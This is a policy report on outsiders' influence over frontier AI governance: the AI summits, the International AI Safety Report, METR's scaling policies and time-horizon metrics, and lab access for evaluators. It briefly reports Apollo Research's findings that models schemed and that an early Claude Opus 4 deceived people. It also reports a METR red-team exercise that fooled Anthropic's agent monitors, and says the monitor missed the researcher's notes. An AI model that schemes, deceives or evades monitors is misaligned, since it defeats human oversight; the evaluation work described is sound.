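The Commission's tone has hardened since. Asked on September 11 about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order." He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly made that threat over specific incidents before. The AI Office has to find out what went wrong inside a lab before the Commission can carry out the threat. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

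## What have outsiders contributed to the AI summits?

Governments have also tried to reach international agreement on AI, mostly at a series of summits that began in 2023. The summits produce joint statements and voluntary promises but can't make law. The first one also led to a regular scientific report. The host government picks the guests and sets most of the agenda, so nonprofits and academics depend on a host that wants to hear from them.

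### How the Bletchley summit came about

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the labs' part in it. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said Sunak surprised the three men by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release.

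The official statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), confirms part of this. It lists "existential threats" as a subject discussed and records that the three agreed to work with a new government task force. It does not mention early access to models, which Sunak announced about three weeks later. The dates are also hard to reconcile, because the meeting took place on May 24 but the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the declaration, did not publish it until May 30. The lab chiefs may have signed early and Sunak may have heard about it, or Time's sources may have mixed up two conversations.

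If the account is right, a nonprofit organized the warning, and Sunak noticed it because the heads of AI labs had signed it. In June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us," which is decent evidence that the lab heads' signatures mattered to him. But Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, also signed, and Sunak could have had them in mind too.

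The government had already set up the task force in April with £100 million, so the lab chiefs did not come up with the idea at that meeting. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay that urged governments to slow the race to "God-like AI." DIGIT also names Matt Clifford, who runs a company that invests in start-ups, and Jonathan Black, a former senior official, as people the government brought in. They led the preparations for the summit. In September the task force appointed Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had not yet joined the American institute, to its advisory board.

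People outside the labs did much of the preparation for the Bletchley summit. Most were well-connected investors and officials rather than campaigners, and their appointments don't show who first thought of holding a summit.

### What the British institute could and could not get

At Bletchley, Sunak announced that the task force would become the AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was the first state body able to run serious tests on frontier models, and it hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to run them.

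The labs still controlled what the government's testers could see. According to Time, officials asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed much deeper inspection. The labs refused, and the officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface. The officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides then agreed that the labs would not log the government's tests, so that lab employees could not watch, and that the testers would not enter classified information.

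By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. It often kept private both its results and whether the company had acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told Time that under a voluntary system it is hard to avoid having to stay on good terms with the labs. Like its American counterpart, the institute needs the labs' permission, and a nonprofit evaluator is in an even weaker position.

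### Who was at Bletchley, and who complained

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society organizations, 40 industry organizations, 27 visiting governments and 7 international bodies as participants. The safety groups that attended included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy. The categories are somewhat loose, since the civil society group includes the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that trains its own models, while the evaluator Apollo Research appears under industry. Reclassifying a few organizations would not change the overall balance, which is strong evidence against the claim that organizations need frontier models to gain access.

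Other parts of civil society felt shut out. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter criticizing the summit as a closed event preoccupied with remote risks. They wanted more of a say for the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

Before the summit, Clifford, one of the organizers, said only about 100 people would attend because the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He expected attendees to be split roughly between ministers, company chiefs, academics and civil society. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government (2023) promised chances to join "an inclusive debate" beforehand and said it would invite those "who have already done thinking in this area."

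That explains why the list was short, but not why it favored some groups. The summit was about frontier risks, so it naturally suited organizations that worked on them. But the organizers also invited the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both critics of that focus.

The critics had a better case about the second day, when Sunak gathered a small group of governments and leading companies to agree on the plan for testing models. Perrigo (2023) noted in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that the promise of early access to models came with few details. Outsiders had taken part in the general discussion, but the agreement was between the companies that owned the models and the governments that might regulate them.

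The summit's main public document was the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed it. China was one of them, and nobody has since got China to sign a text so clearly about safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, led by Bengio. He published an interim version before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The British government commissions the assessment, according to IISD, a research institute that tracks international negotiations. The report's secretariat is split between the AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded.

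Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out how they produced the latest edition:

1. A team of more than 30 writers drafts the text. They come from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and none of them lists a frontier lab as an employer.
2. Specialists review early drafts of the parts they know about.
3. A full draft goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
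4. The writers decide which comments to accept. They have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has the final responsibility.

About 30 civil society organizations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition. Outsiders wrote the report and the labs submitted comments, a reversal of their usual roles. The labs also influence the report through the evidence they release. For example, its finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks rests on security analyses by AI companies.

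This is the strongest case of academic influence at the summits, because an academic got control of a text that dozens of governments had asked for. The report has kept that status under several governments and through a large change in the summits' focus. The trade-off is that it makes no policy recommendations. Governments that disagree about regulation can all support a summary of the science and draw their own conclusions.

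The International AI Safety Report's effect on policy is hard to trace. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents it to the public and names the Australians who took part. These are endorsements, and no policy changed because of them. The 2025 edition has a closer link to legislation, because the California governor's working group cited it in the report that led to the expansion of SB 53. Two of the working group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped write the 2026 edition, so some of the same experts advised on both. Still, nobody has tied a particular clause of SB 53 to the international report.

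Its support has a conspicuous gap, because the countries named as having nominated panel members include China but not the United States, where most of the frontier labs are.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid overlapping with a new United Nations scientific panel. That choice is sensible, but the outsiders who complained about Bletchley now find less of what concerns them in the summits' main scientific publication.

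### The promises companies made in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, with "select" guests from industry, academia and civil society. The governments signed several statements. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union backed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU backed a ministers' statement.

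The most important result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, including every major American lab and China's Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

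Only a developer can promise to hold back its own model, so no outsider could have filled this role. But the companies mattered in Seoul because they were the source of the danger, which is not the kind of influence people have in mind when they recommend building AI to gain a say in policy. If a safety-minded lab had never been founded, one fewer company would have signed, but there would also have been one fewer developer to restrain.

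It is unclear who drafted the safety commitments announced at the 2024 Seoul summit. The British government says that it and South Korea "secured" them, whereas AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, labels them a proposal from a private company. That label may be only a filing category. Outsiders had helped to develop the idea of a safety framework, and several praised the commitments in the official announcement. Beth Barnes of METR welcomed the agreement on "red lines" for dangerous development. Bengio was also pleased, but wrote that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany voluntary commitments.

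His caution was reasonable, because each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" only "as appropriate." More organizations joined in the following months. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A signatory that doesn't publish or update one faces no penalty, except under later laws such as SB 53.

### From safety to investment

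Governments left Seoul intending to work with companies, academics and civil society on proposals about severe risks for the next summit, in Paris. But the subject had changed by the time that summit took place in February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment, most of it private. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

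The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction a year later. Hundreds of thousands of people came, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind posed for photographs with Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, wrote that the event, like Paris, was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, which contained no concrete commitments to regulate. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, counts 91 endorsers, including international organizations.

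What companies promised at each summit shows the change most clearly.

| Summit | What governments signed | What companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Recognition of serious frontier risks | Early access for government testers |
| Seoul, 2024 | Statements on safety, innovation and inclusivity | Safety frameworks, and a promise to withhold models that are too dangerous |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the US and Britain | Investment in France |
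| New Delhi, 2026 | General declaration on sharing AI's benefits | Data on how people use AI, better performance in neglected languages, and business deals |

The safety groups lost influence over the summit agenda, but they had never controlled it. They had a sympathetic host in Sunak, who lost an election in July 2024. The groups remained as active as before, and Bengio's report was ready for the summits in both Paris and New Delhi.

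The summits' turn away from safety also doesn't seem to be the result of a takeover by the labs. They did good business in New Delhi, but they had been prominent from the start, and at least one of them disliked the new direction. Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity." The executives didn't play down the danger in New Delhi either. Altman suggested there that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Safety still didn't stay on the agenda, which suggests that talking to leaders from inside a frontier lab isn't enough to keep it there.

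A change in what governments wanted explains more. France and India both hoped to build up their own AI industries. The Trump administration, which took office three weeks before Paris, opposed international rules, and its representative in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings (2026) describes a shift from safety to adoption and development, and says Washington may still accept voluntary cooperation. The labs probably contributed to this shift through structural power, since a government that hopes for a data center has a reason to accommodate them even if they don't argue for anything.

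Anton Leicht told Perrigo that frontier AI production is so concentrated in the United States, and to some extent China, that nothing forces a global conversation. On that view, most of the governments at the summits are outsiders too. Despite having votes, armies and ministries, they struggle to influence a technology that other countries' companies make.

### Safety returns in Bridgetown

Norway and Finland, neither of which has a frontier lab, issued a call to control frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission have signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Macron, whose own summit had shifted its focus to investment, won backing for a separate call from 17 states and 10 AI developers. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

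On November 23, Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to a Chinese news report (Tan, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Outside experts have been asking for much the same things, though Guterres's envoy stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

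The summit's call to action focused on investment in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared pools of chips to give those countries basic computing power. Although the meeting was about safety, the first priority for many governments was to have some AI of their own.

The next summit in the original series will take place in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and puts Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans. A Swiss minister has called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according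 to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Two Emirati AI developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Seoul commitments.

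## Can outsiders set technical standards for models they do not own?

California's SB 53, the European Code of Practice and the promises companies made in Seoul all rely on safety frameworks. A nonprofit worked out the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so their history is a good case for judging how far people who own no frontier model can decide how labs test theirs.

### From a nonprofit's proposal to state law

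On September 26, 2023, ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, published a proposal for what it called responsible scaling policies. The project became a separate nonprofit that December and took the name METR. As METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines it, such a policy specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue releasing models or making them more capable. The proposal has five parts:

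- Limits are the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue.
- Protections are the measures that a developer needs to contain the risks, such as security against theft of the weights.
- Evaluation covers the procedures for noticing early that a model is approaching a limit.
- Response is a commitment to pause if a model passes a limit and the developer can't improve its protections quickly.
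- Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its commitments, and that it doesn't change them hastily or in secret.

One of METR's examples was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft. The developer would not use the model, even internally, if it couldn't stop users from getting that help. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would secure them as well as possible and develop no more models with that ability until its security improved.

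According to AISafety.info, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, which had four safety levels. The policy came out a week before METR's proposal, but METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. The idea therefore came from people outside the labs who knew them well.

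Politicians were also discussing responsible scaling by then. METR's page cites a press release by a California state senator and a speech by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. These are good evidence of influence because the phrase is distinctive and the documents are dated, although the politicians could have picked the phrase up from Anthropic.

METR predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice, and SB 53 made it compulsory for the largest developers.

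METR contributed the structure, in which a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. The labs wrote almost everything else. Each lab chooses which capabilities to test for, sets its own thresholds and tests, decides which protections are good enough, and can revise these decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its protections fell behind, Time reported.

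METR's proposal had similarly allowed a developer to continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

METR got most of the form it wanted but much less of the substance. SB 53 requires a framework, but the framework doesn't have to include a commitment to pause. That commitment would restrict a lab more than any other part of METR's proposal, and it has had the least success.

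### Influence by measurement

Evaluators can also influence policy by deciding what people measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

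probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how fast the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). It could complete 25-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, so on the curve GPT-5 has a 66 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

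Later models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

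The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon for any one model. METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would need for them, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

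*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though each is a tenfold increase.

A horizon of a week also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

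Governments have adopted the time-horizon measure, at least for tracking progress. The UK AI Security Institute has reported the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the progress of AI agents in the same way. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists "government risk tracking" as one purpose of its work. However, California and the European Union use the amount of computing used in training, not time horizon, to determine which models their laws regulate, so METR has influenced how officials describe AI progress more than which models they regulate.

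Apollo Research, a London evaluator, has gained influence in the narrower field of testing whether models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. In December 2024 it reported that five of the six models it tested schemed in at least one of its experiments. The next spring it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version after further training. Anthropic felt it had to respond to Apollo's evidence, but it decided for itself whether its response was good enough.

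### What the labs let evaluators see

Like the government testers in Britain and the United States, a nonprofit evaluator needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model or to learn how the lab uses it internally. METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a pilot risk report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, plus answers to questions | Redacted the public version of its own report |
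| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit METR's summary |
| Review of a risk report's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

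The details in the first two rows come from METR (2025) and METR (2026), and those in the third from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR has had similar cooperation from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could go rogue, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

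Inside access can reveal weaknesses that no test of a public model would. One METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents "with modest effort," according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). The software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had covered the researcher's notes, which would be harder for a real model to keep private.

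In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. It connected this access to the White House accord. The consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio are also evaluating its models. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

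### The redacted assessment

The largest test of these arrangements so far was METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A lab whose models help build better models could advance faster than outsiders can respond. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the study for eleven weeks. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

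METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*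 (2026), METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

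The review also made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, it privately gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone with access to both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

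Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position can restrain a lab. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and because the company can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

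The criticism of METR's authority is stronger than the criticism of its independence. METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold and that the company had withheld the best evidence, which a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to do. But METR couldn't make Anthropic act on the possible crossing or share the evidence.

### What legally required access would change

The assessment has since led to a dispute between Anthropic and the British Parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on December 4 to provide the unredacted text. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work"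 and called it a trade-off. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that reasons for not publishing the text do not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risks.

A nonprofit's report gave legislators the basis for an inquiry, but the lab still controlled the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena that evidence.

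The European Union already has a stronger power. The Commission can inspect general-purpose models, including their source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. These experts would not need the lab's invitation, could not lose access by annoying the lab, and would not have to let it edit their conclusions.

Even with legal access, the public might not see much more. The Act protects trade secrets, and Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, most of whose findings stay confidential. Governments can also withhold results, as CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its research suggests. Legal access would mainly change who can see the evidence and who can act on it.

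Outsiders also lack reliable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing labs is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Labs don't usually make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks standards can't develop while readers have to trust judgments they can't inspect, so redactions hinder the science as well as oversight. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that regulators can't use safety benchmarks the way they use car crash tests, because a model's scores don't indicate how it will behave in real use.

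### The formal standards bodies

Most industries get their technical standards from official bodies rather than nonprofits like METR. Four of these bodies matter most for AI, and they differ in who may take part.

| Body | Who takes part | What its standards do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, a US government institute | Anyone may comment, but government staff decide | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO, the international standards organization | One national standards body per country, each of which sends experts | Voluntary standards, which companies can pay an auditor to certify |
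| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a European committee | Experts from national standards bodies | Following an approved standard counts as evidence of complying with the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | Shared advice and information among members |

NIST is the easiest for outsiders to reach. Congress told it to write a risk management framework for AI, and it published one in January 2023 after receiving about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. The framework describes how any organization should govern, identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, but it doesn't limit the capabilities a model may have. METR later commented on a draft supplement about generative AI (*Comments on NIST's draft document "AI Risk Management Framework"*). There is no public evidence that its comments changed the text, and studies of other agencies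 suggest that such comments often don't.

Outsiders can in principle join ISO and the European committee, JTC 21, but taking part is expensive. An expert has to join through a national body and then attend meetings for years, usually without pay from the committee. Large companies can spare staff for that. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies. The EU pays a few organizations, such as the consumer group ANEC, to represent the public, but they can't vote.

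Many of those companies train no frontier models, so the cost of taking part keeps out more people than any rule about building AI does. JTC 21 also matters less for frontier models than its role suggests, because it is writing standards for high-risk uses such as hiring software, while the Code of Practice covers the most capable models. The main ISO standard on AI, published in 2023, likewise covers how a company should manage AI but doesn't specify which dangerous capabilities to test for. METR and the labs filled the gap that these formal bodies left at the frontier.

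Only the Frontier Model Forum makes building frontier models a condition of membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, two months before METR published its proposal, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and it publishes advice on writing safety frameworks and running the tests they require. A company that gave up frontier development would lose its place there, so the Forum is a clear example of access that depends on building frontier models. But the Forum can't bind anyone, and members who want to weaken a practice have as much say as those who want to strengthen it.

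Governments may take over some of the work of setting standards. A British minister told Parliament on December 3 that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). If other governments adopt the standards, the institute, which trains no frontier models, will have more influence over testing than any nonprofit has had.

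### Do safety standards keep regulation away?

Some scholars think that outsiders who write standards for labs may be helping the labs avoid regulation. The worry follows from Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, which argues that technical safety claims can steer officials towards voluntary standards. A legislator has less reason to impose anything else once a lab can point to a framework, a test and a friendly evaluator, even if the evaluator is entirely sincere.

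In its 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI asked the state to accept voluntary cooperation in place of a legal duty, which fits the argument well. Safety frameworks also gave legislators a modest alternative to licensing or a ban on releasing dangerous models, which they might otherwise have considered.

METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future." METR expanded this passage a month after publication because readers worried that it would give the opposite impression. METR thought that labs could try out tests and procedures quickly, and that governments could then build on the ones that worked, probably with stricter requirements than the labs had chosen.

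Events since then mostly support METR. California, New York and Illinois turned the voluntary practice into law within three years, and the European Code requires more outside testing than the labs had promised on their own. If frameworks had kept regulation away, the companies that already had them would not have needed to lobby against SB 53. Yew and Judge have a stronger case about content, because the state laws still let each lab choose its own thresholds. Nobody can tell whether legislators would have set thresholds themselves if the labs had never written any, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which came closer to doing so.

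## Have safety organizations changed public opinion?

Safety groups have also appealed directly to the public, which doesn't require a frontier model. American opinion is now close to what they would have hoped for. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But the campaigns are only one of many reasons people have had to worry about AI.

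### What the campaigns asked for

| Effort | What it asked for | Signatures or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 signatures |
| Center for AI Safety's statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of scientists, executives and others |
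| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, September 2025 | An international halt to the race towards superintelligence | New York Times bestseller |
| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 signatures |
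| ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers | Binding rules for the most powerful AI systems | More than 100 British parliamentarians by December 2025 |
| Team Human, 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers |

No lab paused because of the 2023 letter, and no government has banned superintelligence. But a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, responded quickly to the letter, calling in April 2023 for a world summit on AI. British prime minister Rishi Sunak reportedly raised the one-sentence statement on extinction with the lab chiefs, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the Parliament that September.

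The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction but neither of the Future of Life Institute's appeals. Their signatures probably explain some of the attention the statement got, since a warning is more surprising when it comes from the people who make the product. The institute's October 2025 statement had many more signers, from a wider range that included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. It had no comparable documented effect on heads of government, so signatures from lab chiefs seem to add to a statement's influence.

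ControlAI, a nonprofit that started in Britain, briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks them to support a public statement. Its list of supporters is good evidence that a group can get access without a frontier model, but weaker evidence of influence, because supporting the statement doesn't commit a lawmaker to any vote. ControlAI gets some of its best material from the labs. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) based the group's warning on OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models, and on a report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses such dangers.

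Team Human works through popular video makers such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt. The subscriber total on its sign-up page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, overstates Team Human's audience, because many people follow several of the channels and many subscribers will never see the appeal. The page collects signatures, which the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels this fall, and asks for a postal code so that each signature can go to the signer's representative.

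### How opinion has moved

Two polling questions have been repeated over a long enough period to show whether opinion changed during the campaigns. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. YouGov (2023) asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November and in later surveys.

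| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| Mid-2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| Late 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

Nearly all of Pew's increase came between December 2022 and the middle of 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT was only a few weeks old when the period began. Two polls aren't enough to separate their effects. The later results are easier to interpret, since Pew's figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent even though a bestselling book and a statement with more than 100,000 signatures came out in that time.

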